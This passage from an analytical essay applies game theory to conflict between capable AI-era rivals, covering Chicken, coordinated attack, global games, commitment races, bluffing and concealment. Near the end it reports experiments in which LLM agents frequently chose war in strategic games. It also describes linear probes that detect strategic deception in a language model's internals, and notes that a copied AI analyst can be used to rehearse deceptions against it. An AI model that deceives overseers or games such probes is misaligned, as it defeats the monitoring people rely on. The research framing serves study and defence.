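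Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies that contains every strategy a computer could carry out, along with the best responses to beliefs about the set. They proved that agents using Thompson sampling can approach an equilibrium even if they don't know the rules of the game at first. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, with likelier ones more likely to be picked, and acts on it for a while. An agent that always does what currently looks best may fail, because it may never test an action it wrongly considers too dangerous.

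Wyeth and colleagues found that this work had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they solved it. Under their solution, players of matching pennies who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability. Nachbar's theorem does not apply because some random strategies in the set have no corresponding deterministic strategy. Foster and Young's does not apply because payoffs in this setting cannot vary by arbitrary amounts, and because the oracle can make two options exactly equal in value.

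Meulemans and colleagues solved a related problem for agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Predicting their own actions matters most when these agents meet near-copies of themselves. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that an ideal predictor of this general type can also learn part of a pattern when the rest follows no rule. For example, if every second digit in a sequence repeats the digit before it and the others are arbitrary, the predictor can learn the repetition. An AI might similarly learn that a rival always answers a certain provocation the same way, even if it can predict little else about the rival.

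These results show that no logical barrier prevents equals from predicting each other. In a game like matching pennies, however, each player eventually learns that the other's choices are as unpredictable as coin flips.

### What these solutions leave out

The strategies in these proofs are limit-computable, which means a program can approximate them with a series of estimates that converge on the right answer. Leike and colleagues compare limit computation to an algorithm that gives a preliminary answer whenever one stops it. Someone computing pi can work out how many digits are correct so far, but here there may be no way to calculate how far off the current estimate is, or how long it will take to get a good one. The proofs therefore don't guarantee that an AI with an hour to answer an ultimatum would have a good estimate in time.

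Learning also takes observations. Meulemans and colleagues note that a Bayesian predictor's total loss has an upper limit that depends on how much weight its initial beliefs gave to the truth, and they describe the convergence as very fast. In Kusum's version, the limit grows with the length of the shortest description of the strategy. For a deterministic strategy whose shortest description is 1,000 bits long, the limit equals the loss from about 1,000 rounds of coin-flip guessing, ignoring a fixed overhead. Such learning is fast for two trading programs that meet a million times a day, but two states may face each other in only a few serious crises, and a crisis without precedent offers no earlier rounds to learn from.

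The agents must also share more than rivals normally would. Wyeth and colleagues admit that it is hard to justify assuming all players use the same reflective oracle, though they speculate that members of a common culture might share something like one. Meulemans and colleagues assume that agents share a set of hypotheses about the world.

### Crashing with correct beliefs

A wrong prediction in matching pennies doesn't cause conflict that hurts both players, because whatever one loses the other wins. In Chicken, by contrast, both drivers want to avoid a crash. Suppose each driver gets 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10.

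Write q for the chance that B goes straight. A's average results are then

going straight: 1 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 1 − 11q

swerving: 0 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = −q.

The expected payoffs from going straight and swerving are equal when q is 0.1. If each driver goes straight one time in ten, neither can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. They crash one time in a hundred. Each gets −0.1 on average, though each would get 0 if both always swerved.

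Neither driver has a false belief. Each knows the payoffs and knows that the other will go straight with probability 0.1. The crash is still a miscalculation, because it comes from a gamble on something unknown, but a better model of the other driver would not prevent it. Until the other driver chooses an action, 0.1 is the best forecast anyone could make.

One crash in a hundred may sound tolerable, but after 69 such encounters the chance of at least one crash is about 50 percent. The rate depends heavily on how bad a crash is:

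| Cost of a crash to each driver | Chance that each goes straight | Chance of a crash | Average result for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | −0.01 |

In this equilibrium, the drivers are so much more careful when a crash would be worse that the average loss falls. Unpredictability therefore seems more likely to cause frequent small conflicts than rare catastrophes, at least if the parties correctly estimate how bad a crash would be.

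Capable agents may not end up in this equilibrium. Chicken has two others, in which one driver always goes straight, the other always swerves, and they never crash. But each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves, and if the drivers are alike and have no history together, they have no basis for choosing between the two. In real crises, one side can also often move first and the other respond, which removes much of the danger. The example fits best when each side must choose before seeing what the other has done.

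A one-sided advantage in prediction would prevent crashes, but it might not benefit the predictor. If A can always tell what B will do, and B knows this, B can go straight. A will foresee it and swerve, leaving A with −1 and B with 1. A would win every round of matching pennies with the same ability. If both drivers think they are facing a perfect predictor, both may go straight and crash.

### Shared signals and readable code

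The two drivers can do better if they both see the same coin toss. They agree that A goes straight on heads and B goes straight on tails, while the other swerves. They never crash, and each gets 0 on average instead of −0.1. Nobody has to enforce the agreement, because either driver would do worse by breaking it. The one due to swerve would get −10 instead of −1 by going straight, and the one due to go straight would give up its gain by swerving.

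This is a strong reply to the Chicken example, and AI systems could easily generate such a signal. But they would have to agree beforehand on a signal and its meaning, and each would have to be confident that the other was following it. A party that thinks it can win more than half the time may also refuse a fair coin, so the two might have to bargain over the odds first.

The other way to avoid these limits is for agents to read each other's code. Meulemans and colleagues cite a long line of research on such agents. Foster and Young's theorem does not cover them, and Oesterheld's design keeps them from simulating each other forever. But a program that can read its opponent has the same problem as the perfect predictor. In Chicken, if the opponent's code always goes straight, the reader's best reply is to swerve. Each designer therefore has a reason to write a program that never swerves,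 and if both do, the programs crash even though each can read the other perfectly.

A better program would follow a shared coin toss whenever the other program does the same. Two such programs would never crash into each other, but their designers still have to decide what the programs should do on meeting one that always goes straight. If they swerve, they lose only 1, but other designers learn that they can gain by building programs that always go straight. If they go straight, they remove that incentive, but they crash into every such program that someone has built anyway.

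## Coordination failure among perfect reasoners who lack common knowledge

The game of Chicken is dangerous because each driver wants the other to give way. But two parties can also end up fighting when both prefer peace to every other outcome, even a successful surprise attack. This can happen even if both reason perfectly, because they may lack common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when both parties know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

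### The coordinated attack problem

In 1978 the computer scientist Jim Gray described two generals camped on separate hilltops above an enemy. If both attack at dawn they win, but if only one attacks, that general loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn. A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends back a confirmation. B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and A won't attack without it, so A has to confirm the confirmation.

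No number of messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. If some number were enough, there would be a smallest such number. The general who sent the last of those messages would attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals never attack alone, the other would have to attack whether it arrived or not. The last message would therefore be unnecessary, so the original number was not the smallest, which is a contradiction.

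Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explained the failure in terms of common knowledge. They proved that generals who are certain to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack. They also proved that if any message might fail to arrive, messages can't create common knowledge. A fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have done so with no messages at all. (Parties who share a clock have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five, but they don't need messages for that.)

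Guaranteed delivery does not create common knowledge if the delivery time is uncertain. Suppose every message arrives either at once or a second later. The sender has to wait a second to be sure a message has arrived. The receiver can't tell how long the message took, so it has to wait a second after receiving it to be sure that the sender knows it has arrived. Each further level of knowledge takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the two never reach it.

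These generals insist on certainty, which few real decision-makers do. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, show that if the generals accept a small risk and reliably follow orders, one message is enough. A attacks after sending it and B attacks if it arrives, so they fail to coordinate only if the messenger doesn't get through. The coordination problem returns when each general decides for itself on the day whether to attack.

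### A crisis with automatic confirmations

As the economist Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), players who are willing to take risks can still fail to coordinate after a very large number of successful messages. His argument also works for a crisis in which the two sides need to coordinate on restraint. Suppose A and B each choose between waiting and attacking, with these results:

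| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4 each | A −6, B 2 |
| **A attacks** | A 2, B −6 | −2 each |

Write q for the chance that the other side attacks. The average results are then

waiting: 4 × (1 − q) − 6 × q = 4 − 10q

attacking: 2 × (1 − q) − 2 × q = 2 − 4q.

Attacking is better once q exceeds one third. If the payoffs are common knowledge, both sides waiting is an equilibrium, and so is both sides attacking.

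Suppose that one time in a hundred the world is in a bad state, in which a surprise attack on a waiting opponent is worth 6 instead of 2. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does. Only A learns the state. If the state is good, A's computer automatically sends an all-clear, B's computer confirms it, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a one in a thousand chance of getting lost. Each side sees which messages it has received and then chooses whether to attack or wait.

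1. In the bad state, A attacks.
2. Suppose B has received nothing. The bad state has a probability of 0.01, and a good state with a lost all-clear has a probability of 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.001. B therefore puts the chance of the bad state at about 91 percent. A attacks in that state, so B attacks too.
3. Suppose A knows the state is good but has received no confirmation. Either the all-clear got lost, which has a probability of 0.001, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which has a probability of 0.999 × 0.001. The first is slightly more likely. A therefore thinks it more likely than not that B has received nothing and will attack, so A attacks.
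4. Suppose B has received the all-clear but no reply to its confirmation. By the same calculation, B thinks it more likely than not that the confirmation got lost. In that case A will attack, so B attacks.

The same argument applies for any number of messages. In the good state, an average of 999 messages get through before one fails. By then both sides know that the state is good, know that the other knows, and so on through hundreds of levels. They still attack, and each gets −2 when it could have had 4. Neither is making a mistake, given what the other will do.

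A less reliable channel would allow a peaceful equilibrium. If one message in twenty got lost, B would learn much less from silence and would put the chance of the bad state at about 17 percent. Because that is below one third, B could wait whatever it received, and A could then wait in every good state. Raising the channel's reliability from 95 to 99.9 percent removes this equilibrium.

The result also depends on how badly an attack hurts a side that waits. If that side lost 3 instead of 6, attacking would be better only when q was above two thirds. In step 3, A's q is only slightly above one half, so A could wait and the argument would stop there.

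A system that confirms messages forever is artificial, but Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that the conclusion still holds with more realistic timing. It also holds with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once, and it may hold when players choose whether to send messages.

### Why a single message works better

Suppose instead that A's computer sends the all-clear once and B's never confirms it. In the good state, A knows there is only a one in a thousand chance that B has heard nothing and will attack. Waiting is worth 3.99 to A on average and attacking about 2, so A waits. B also waits if the message arrives, because it knows that A is waiting. They keep the peace in 99.9 percent of good states. (Both attacking is still an equilibrium, so the single message makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.)

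Confirmations do harm because their absence is bad news. If A doesn't expect a reply, it has no reason to worry when none comes.

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced common p-belief, which explains why the two cases differ. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone does, and so on. In the crisis, peace is possible if the good state is common p-belief with p of at least two thirds. When the single all-clear arrives, p is 0.999. With endless confirmations, the two sides can reach hundreds of levels of knowledge, but p never reaches one half, because the side still waiting for a reply always doubts that its last message arrived.

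Even something very close to common knowledge may not be enough when the parties choose from a continuous range. Morris and Shin imagine the two generals in peacetime, trying to meet along a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather. One of them sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is almost always right. Each does best by standing at the average of the places where the other might be. This pulls their dry-weather and wet-weather spots together until they are the same, so the generals can do no better than ignore the weather. Two armies that want to match their troop levels to a changing threat might have similar trouble, though choosing from a few fixed alert levels would avoid it.

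### Slightly different estimates of the same situation

The same failure can occur when the two sides exchange no messages. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies games in which each player privately observes the payoffs with a small error. Suppose neither side in the crisis knows exactly what mutual peace is worth, and each has a private estimate that is usually within 0.1 of the true value.

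If peace is worth less than 2, attacking is always better. Suppose A's estimate is 2.01. A thinks there is nearly an even chance that B's estimate is below 2 and that B will attack. At even odds, attacking is worth 0 on average, and waiting is worth the value of peace minus 6, divided by 2, so waiting is better only if peace is worth more than 6. A therefore attacks. A side whose estimate is 2.1 then has to worry that its opponent's estimate is 2.01 and that the opponent will attack. The same reasoning applies to each higher estimate until it reaches 6. If the true value is 4, both sides attack, even though each has measured that value almost perfectly.

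In a symmetric game like this one, an action is risk-dominant if it is the better choice against an opponent equally likely to take either action. For a broad class of two-player, two-action games, van Damme and Carlsson proved that players must choose the risk-dominant action as the errors shrink towards zero. Morris and Shin (2000) add in *Global Games* that this doesn't require much sophistication, since each player only has to choose as if the other were tossing a coin.

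This weakens the case that better intelligence will prevent wars. If both sides cut their errors from 0.1 to 0.0001, they still attack. A public estimate would help more, even if it were less accurate, because each side would know what the other had seen. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, report that such public information can restore multiple equilibria. They also report a criticism of the whole approach, that it is unclear what these noisy signals are in real life.

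Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, used this theory to study deterrence. In their model, two groups live in peace until one attacks, and each has a slightly different private estimate of what peace is worth. A group may be tempted to attack by what it would gain from attacking a peaceful neighbour, or by what it would save by attacking when its neighbour is about to attack. Only the first temptation affects whether peace is possible when the groups have common knowledge, but both do when estimates are private, however small the errors.

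Adding weapons can therefore make peace harder to keep. The table shows the crisis with different numbers, but the value of peace is always 4. Peace can survive small private errors only if the figure in the fifth column is above one half.

| Situation | Attack a side that waits | Wait and suffer an attack | Both attack | Attacking is better if q is above | Peace possible with small errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
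| Original crisis | 2 | −6 | −2 | 0.33 | No |
| More weapons | 1 | −10 | −3 | 0.30 | No |
| Hugely destructive weapons | −20 | −30 | −28 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Peacekeepers who arrive late | 2.5 | −3 | −2 | 0.60 | Yes |

In the second row, a side gains less than before by attacking a peaceful neighbour, but suffering an attack is so much worse that both sides become more nervous. In the last row, the peacekeepers reduce the attacker's losses from war, which would weaken deterrence if everything were common knowledge. They help here because they reduce the victim's losses even more. Chassang and Padro i Miquel also find that unequal strength can help, since the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side gains little by striking first. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to deter an attack.

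### How people and language models behave

Economists widely accept that people don't carry inductions like Rubinstein's through to the end, which helps in the crisis. If each side relaxes after receiving five messages, they keep the peace in about 99 percent of good states. A perfect reasoner that knew its opponent behaved this way could relax too. The danger is greatest when both sides are perfect reasoners and each knows that the other is.

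Current language models often reason too poorly to coordinate even when they have common knowledge. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models different professions and asked them to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. The prompts told both players who knew whose profession, making this common knowledge. When only one player knew the other's profession, Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated as expected almost every time, while most of the 14 models did so in only 20 to 30 percent of games. When neither knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. The models often treated their own private knowledge as if both players had it, a reasoning error that better models should outgrow.

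Models can also fail to notice knowledge they do share. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same set of stories. The models could use this shared knowledge to communicate when told that the other player knew the stories, but showed little sign of doing so when left to work that out for themselves. Models do better when they only need to match each other's choices. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of one model coordinated without messages more often than the equilibrium benchmark in most two-player games, though much less reliably in teams, and larger models were not consistently better.

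Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested a situation closer to a crisis. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet or Gemini chose between attacking and doing nothing over an unknown number of rounds. War broke out in 65 percent of games without communication and 42.5 percent with it. With three agents and no communication, war broke out in 81.3 percent of games.

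Nearly all the wars between two agents started in the first round, before either could have read a message from the other, so the prospect of talking seems to have mattered more than anything the agents wrote. The game differs from the crisis above because the agents' instructions ranked a successful surprise attack above mutual peace. A model could attack out of greed as well as fear, so the experiment is only a partial test of the theory. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Knows Who Knows?* that researchers know much less about how groups of agents form common knowledge than about how one agent infers another's beliefs.

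### Incompatible commitments

Two parties can also fail to coordinate on which peace settlement to accept. In the earlier example, the prize is worth 100, and war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Suppose each can commit to a tough demand, 65 for A and 45 for B, before learning whether the other has done the same.

| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | A 60, B 40 | A 55, B 45 |
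| **A binds itself** | A 65, B 35 | War: A 50, B 30 |

Each side gains 5 by binding itself if the other is flexible, and loses 5 if the other is bound too. Binding is therefore worthwhile for a side that thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to do the same. In the equilibrium where each binds itself half the time, a quarter of disputes end in war, even though, as in Chicken, neither side has a false belief. Clifton treats incompatible commitments as the central example of catastrophic miscoordination, and argues that however skilled the parties are at commitment or disclosure, they must still commit while unsure what others have committed to.

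If one side can see the other's commitment, the first to bind itself wins, like a driver in a game of chicken who is known never to swerve. Each side therefore wants to commit early, before it has learned or thought much, which researchers call the commitment races problem. Better reasoning may not help much if taking the time to reason lets the other side commit first.

One remedy is to make commitments conditional. Clifton suggests a hierarchy in which parties whose demands clash move to a second round of bargaining, and to a third if that fails. But each set of rules favours someone, so the parties may disagree about the rules of the second round just as they disagreed about the prize.

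The parties could also make a clash less harmful by agreeing that if their demands are incompatible, they will settle on a fixed division instead of fighting. But this may change how they bargain. Suppose the fallback gives A 52 and B 48, which both prefer to war. B now has nothing to fear from a clash, so it always binds itself. A does best by giving way and gets 55, less than the 57.5 it averaged in the equilibrium without the fallback, so it would have reason to refuse the agreement even though it looked good for both parties.

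A safe Pareto improvement, developed by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, is meant to avoid this. It replaces war with something less destructive, while each side makes the same demands it would have made if a clash still meant war. Both sides then do at least as well as before, however the bargaining goes. But each has to show that it will bargain as though war were still possible, and Clifton notes that Oesterheld and Conitzer's version relies on strong abilities to commit and disclose.

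A related proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal. Its designers make it respond to threats of some harmless act (Clifton's example is simulating clouds) exactly as it would to threats against what its overseers value. If someone carries out the harmless act, little is lost. A would-be extorter has to believe that the AI responds this way, or it will threaten what the overseers value instead.

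### What the parties could arrange in advance

Capable systems might avoid most of these problems by preparing for them. Morris and Shin write that generals who relied on endless confirmations would be "exceptionally foolish", and better reasoners could choose a single message instead. They have to make that choice before the crisis, because once the confirmations have started, perfect reasoning leads them to attack.

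Being able to read each other's code could help A and B even if the confirmations continued. Morris and Shin show that the generals' failure depends on their inability to commit to a plan beforehand. In the crisis, A and B could show each other programs that wait once the first all-clear has arrived, even if a later reply is missing. Each side would have to be prevented from overriding its own program, because A would want to do so if it received no confirmation.

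A shared record would address the problem more directly. Halpern and Moses note that when processors share one memory and know only what is in it, anything one of them knows is common knowledge. Two rival AI systems could perhaps read their warnings from a log that both trusted. This would not work for information that each side gathers separately and keeps secret, because their estimates would still differ slightly.

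A better communication channel or readable code does not stop a commitment race. Readable code may even speed one up, because there is more reason to commit first when others can check the commitment. A rule for dividing prizes would remove the reason to race if both sides adopted it before either had committed. They would find this easiest before they knew what they would be fighting over, since each could still expect to gain from the rule about as often as it lost.

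## Whether finding out or hiding gains more from capability

Shared logs and readable programs help only if each side lets the other see something true about it, and rivals often have good reasons not to. More capable AI should make each side better at discovering what the other hides, but also better at hiding things itself. The effect on misperception depends on which ability improves more, and that seems to vary with the kind of secret.

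### Why rational parties hide their strength

Fearon shows that the incentive to bluff makes plain statements of resolve uninformative. If A seized less territory whenever B announced it was ready to fight, B would announce it whether or not it was true. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders knew he had reason to say this even if Russia was bluffing, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

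A party can also gain by hiding how ready it is to fight. In the same crisis, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg concealed the strength of German support for Austria so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. This concealment left Germany knowing less about Britain. To keep it up, he avoided asking Britain pointed questions about what it would do in a war, and the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had already become harder.

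China went further in Korea in 1950, hiding most of its army there. In late November, American commanders thought they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", against more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into the country along mountain roads, with orders to stand motionless whenever an aircraft appeared. Hiding them is puzzling, because a visible army might have stopped the American advance without a battle. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) explains that a strong party wants its opponent to think it is strong while they bargain, but weak once they fight.

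A numerical version shows how the two aims fit together. A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and war costs each of them 5. Only A knows whether it is strong or weak, and B thinks the two are equally likely. A makes a demand. If B rejects it, they fight, but B can first mobilise more forces at a further cost of 10.

| | A's chance of winning if B does not mobilise | A's chance of winning if B mobilises |
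|---|---|---|
| Strong A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Weak A | 0.3 | 0.25 |

In Slantchev's model, mobilising is worth 20 to B against a strong A and 5 against a weak one, so B gains from it only if it puts the chance of a strong A above one third. In one equilibrium, a weak A always demands 55, while a strong A demands 85 half the time and 55 otherwise. When B hears a demand for 55, it correctly puts the chance of a strong A at exactly one third, does not mobilise, and rejects the demand half the time. A strong A prefers rejection, because war against an unprepared B is worth 85 to it.

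A strong A does no better by being honest. B rejects three quarters of the demands for 85 and mobilises before fighting, so either demand gets A 70 on average. One time in eight, B fights a strong opponent unprepared, even though all its probabilities were right. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* finds similar behaviour in another model, where resolved states copy unresolved ones to catch the other side off guard.

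Slantchev finds that feints become less common as surprise becomes more valuable. If a strong A's chance of beating an unprepared B rises from 0.9 to 0.95, B will mobilise when it sees a one-in-four chance that A is strong, rather than one in three, and A can then feign weakness only a third of the time. A careful opponent therefore reduces the gain from better concealment, but only if it knows how much damage a surprise could do, which American commanders in 1950 did not.

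### Secrets that survive free proof

A side can sometimes prove its strength easily. In 1862 John Wilder, the Union commander at Munfordville, Kentucky, refused to surrender to a Confederate army until he knew it was as large as claimed. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered without another battle. David Lindsey (2015) tells this story in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* and asks a harder question: why would anyone who could prove their strength this way ever choose not to? He notes that in Slantchev's model, there would be no risk of war if states could credibly prove their strength without giving anything up.

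It does not always do so in Lindsey's own model, because the opponent can also use the proof to decide how to fight. The attacker has one line of attack that everyone understands and another that only the attacker can judge. A defender who learns how good the second one is will guard the right place. If surprise is valuable enough compared with the costs of war, the attacker does better to say nothing and fight, and this can be true of weak attackers as well as strong ones. In 1943 the Allies persuaded the Germans that they might invade Greece, although they had no realistic plan to do so, and this drew German forces away from Sicily.

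A defender can therefore end up at war because it overestimates its opponent and spreads its forces too thinly. Under the simple condition on the gap between two estimates, however, overestimating an opponent could only make a deal easier.

Parties to a dispute sometimes create secrets where none existed. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008) studies two states that begin with no private information and buy weapons before they bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about how much it has bought, even though this creates a risk of war. The reason is clearest when purchases are secret. If B were certain that A had bought a given arsenal, and offered terms to match, A could skip the purchase and get the same terms. B would foresee this, so no predictable level of arms can last. Better forecasting does not help B, because there is no pattern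 to forecast, but seeing the weapons would. Lindsey reports that in Meirowitz and Sartori's model, states stayed at peace when they could reveal their arms perfectly.

A state's ability to hide military investments can be enough to cause a war. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, show that peace prevails when these investments are fully visible, because the threat of a preventive attack deters a state from making large ones. When a state can hide its investments, a rival may attack without conclusive evidence that it is hiding any. Advances in concealment could therefore endanger even a state that is hiding nothing.

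A state may also be unsure of its own strength, and may hold secret exercises or weapons tests to find out. In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) model a state that can pay to learn its strength privately before another state makes a final offer. If learning costs a lot, the state doesn't learn and peace holds. If it costs little, the state always learns, and fights when it turns out to be stronger than the offer assumed. War is most likely at moderate costs, when the side making the offer can't tell whether its counterpart has learned anything. If uncertainty is large compared with the costs of war, that side may make a low offer that some informed counterparts would accept but an uninformed one rejects. AI that made self-assessment cheaper could therefore raise the risk of war, by moving a dispute from high costs to moderate ones, before further reductions lowered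 it.

### Capabilities that stop working once shown

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe military capabilities that, unlike a new tank, may stop working once the enemy has seen them. The United States reportedly developed cyber and electronic methods of disabling North Korean missiles before launch. If North Korea knew which flaws these methods exploited, it could fix them. A state has no good way to deter an opponent with such a capability, because the opponent can't fear what it doesn't know about, is unlikely to believe an announcement without proof, and can prepare a countermeasure after a demonstration.

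Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted Soviet air defence communications. It had other ways to listen, and Soviet air defence was likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

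A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. During the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft existed, but fed it false details about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that partial disclosure can provoke rivals into spending money on defences against something they only partly understand.

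Secrecy can also mislead a weapon's owner about how well it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a hidden weapon tends to underperform if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions, and might not work at all.

Faster countermeasures give rivals more reason to hide. If AI can find and repair a software flaw within hours, a party that hints it has found one in its rival's systems will lose the use of it almost immediately. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) describes the opposite possibility, that if AI made cyberattacks unstoppable, attackers could announce their targets and would gain less from surprise. Lohn thinks it far from clear that AI would give attackers so large an advantage.

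### How often to bluff and how often to believe

Poker lets us calculate exactly how much deception is rational. Suppose the pot holds 100. Player A has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and player B has a hand that beats only the worthless one. A can bet another 100, and B must then either call (match the bet and compare hands) or fold (give up the pot).

By calling, B risks 100 to win 200, so it breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. By bluffing, A risks 100 to win 100, so it breaks even if B calls half the time. These are the equilibrium rates. If A bluffed more often, B would always call, and if B called less often, A would always bluff. Six typical bets then turn out like this:

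| | B calls | B folds |
|---|---|---|
| A has the strong hand (4 bets) | 2 bets, B wrong | 2 bets, B right |
| A is bluffing (2 bets) | 1 bet, B right | 1 bet, B wrong |

B knows the odds exactly and plays perfectly, but in hindsight it is wrong half the time. It could reduce that to a third of the time by always folding, but A would then bet every worthless hand.

Poker programs support this. In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. In 2019 Pluribus, which Carnegie Mellon and Facebook developed together, beat professionals at tables of six. Both programs learned to bluff without being taught to, by playing against copies of themselves, because opponents soon stop calling a player who bets only with good hands.

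Libratus and Pluribus had only cards and bets to go on. In most disputes B also has outside evidence, such as satellite pictures. Suppose B gets a reading of A's hand that is right 75 percent of the time, whichever hand A has. B can fold whenever the reading is "strong" and call two thirds of the time when it is "bluff", so A has to bluff less and B makes fewer mistakes.

| Accuracy of B's reading | Share of A's bets that are bluffs | How often B is wrong |
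|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 33% | 50% |
| 75% | 14% | 21% |
| 90% | 5% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

This is the best case for finding out, because a party with good enough evidence can nearly end bluffing, which better play alone doesn't do. But the accuracy figure already includes the effect of anything A does to spoil B's reading. If A's deception improves as fast as B's sensors, accuracy stays at 75 percent and the rest of that row doesn't change.

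Greater accuracy also doesn't make B's "bluff" readings more trustworthy. In every row, only one in three comes from a real bluff, because A bluffs less until the share falls to that level.

### Traces and decoys

A state preparing for war in secret has to hide many traces, such as fuel purchases, train bookings and cancelled leave. If it had a 90 percent chance of hiding each of 20 independent traces, it would hide all of them only about 12 percent of the time. Analysts have never had time to check everything, but AI systems could. The state's cover stories also have to agree with one another, and 20 false statements make 190 pairs that might conflict. Even if the state keeps its own statements consistent, it can't rewrite records that other people hold.

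The hiding side also has advantages, since it decides what to conceal and when. It can build decoys that cost much less than the weapons they imitate, and a capable AI could give each decoy a plausible pattern of movement and radio traffic. The traces may also be less independent than they look. If most of them pass through a few channels the state controls, one well-planned deception can account for them all.

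Knowing the observer's methods helps a deceiver even more. The American deception about stealth apparently worked so well because a French intelligence source had revealed what Soviet spies were looking for. Green and Long describe how the United States could then prepare false information to match. An AI analyst that a rival could copy would have the same weakness, since the rival could test deceptions on the copy until one worked.

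### Submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence has depended on the contest between finding out and hiding for decades. A state deters a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive one, so it puts them in hardened silos or moves them around on submarines and trucks. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that both methods are failing. In their view, silos offer less protection as weapons become more accurate, and what they call a revolution in remote sensing is making concealed weapons easier to find.

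Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas disagreed with Lieber and Press in *New Era or New Error?* (2018). Another reply is that sensors have improved but that this doesn't matter much. According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, optimists often hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because an attacker will not accept even a small chance of retaliation.

Some arithmetic helps show how high a standard the attacker must meet. Suppose a state has 40 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

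| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 96% |

Sensors that miss one launcher in a hundred still leave a one in three chance of nuclear retaliation. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that finding one launcher doesn't affect the odds of finding the others. If every launcher uses a radio that the attacker has learned to track, the attacker may find all of them or none.

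During the Cold War, the advantage shifted between finding submarines and hiding them. The United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully in the 1960s and kept this secret, for fear that the Soviet Union would make them quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviet Union made its submarines quieter, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the capability. Later, Western tracking improved again, which made concealment harder, and Soviet missiles gained range. The Soviet navy came to rely more on protection and moved the submarines to waters close to home. Holmes describes these "bastions", where aircraft, ships and shore-based missiles could defend the submarines.

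While the United States was secretly tracking Soviet submarines, American leaders could judge the military balance more accurately than before, and Soviet leaders' estimates were less accurate than they realized. A better way of finding things out can widen the gap between two sides' estimates if only one side knows about it. AI that secretly located a rival's submarines would probably have this effect, and its owner would have strong reasons not to correct the rival's mistake.

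### Reading AI systems from inside

If the counterpart is an AI system, an inspector with access to its internals can look for signs of lying in the numbers the system computes as it answers. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on these numbers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. When set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat answers, the classifier caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers in their tests. No lie detector for humans is nearly as accurate, but the researchers still judged the classifier too weak to be a robust defence.

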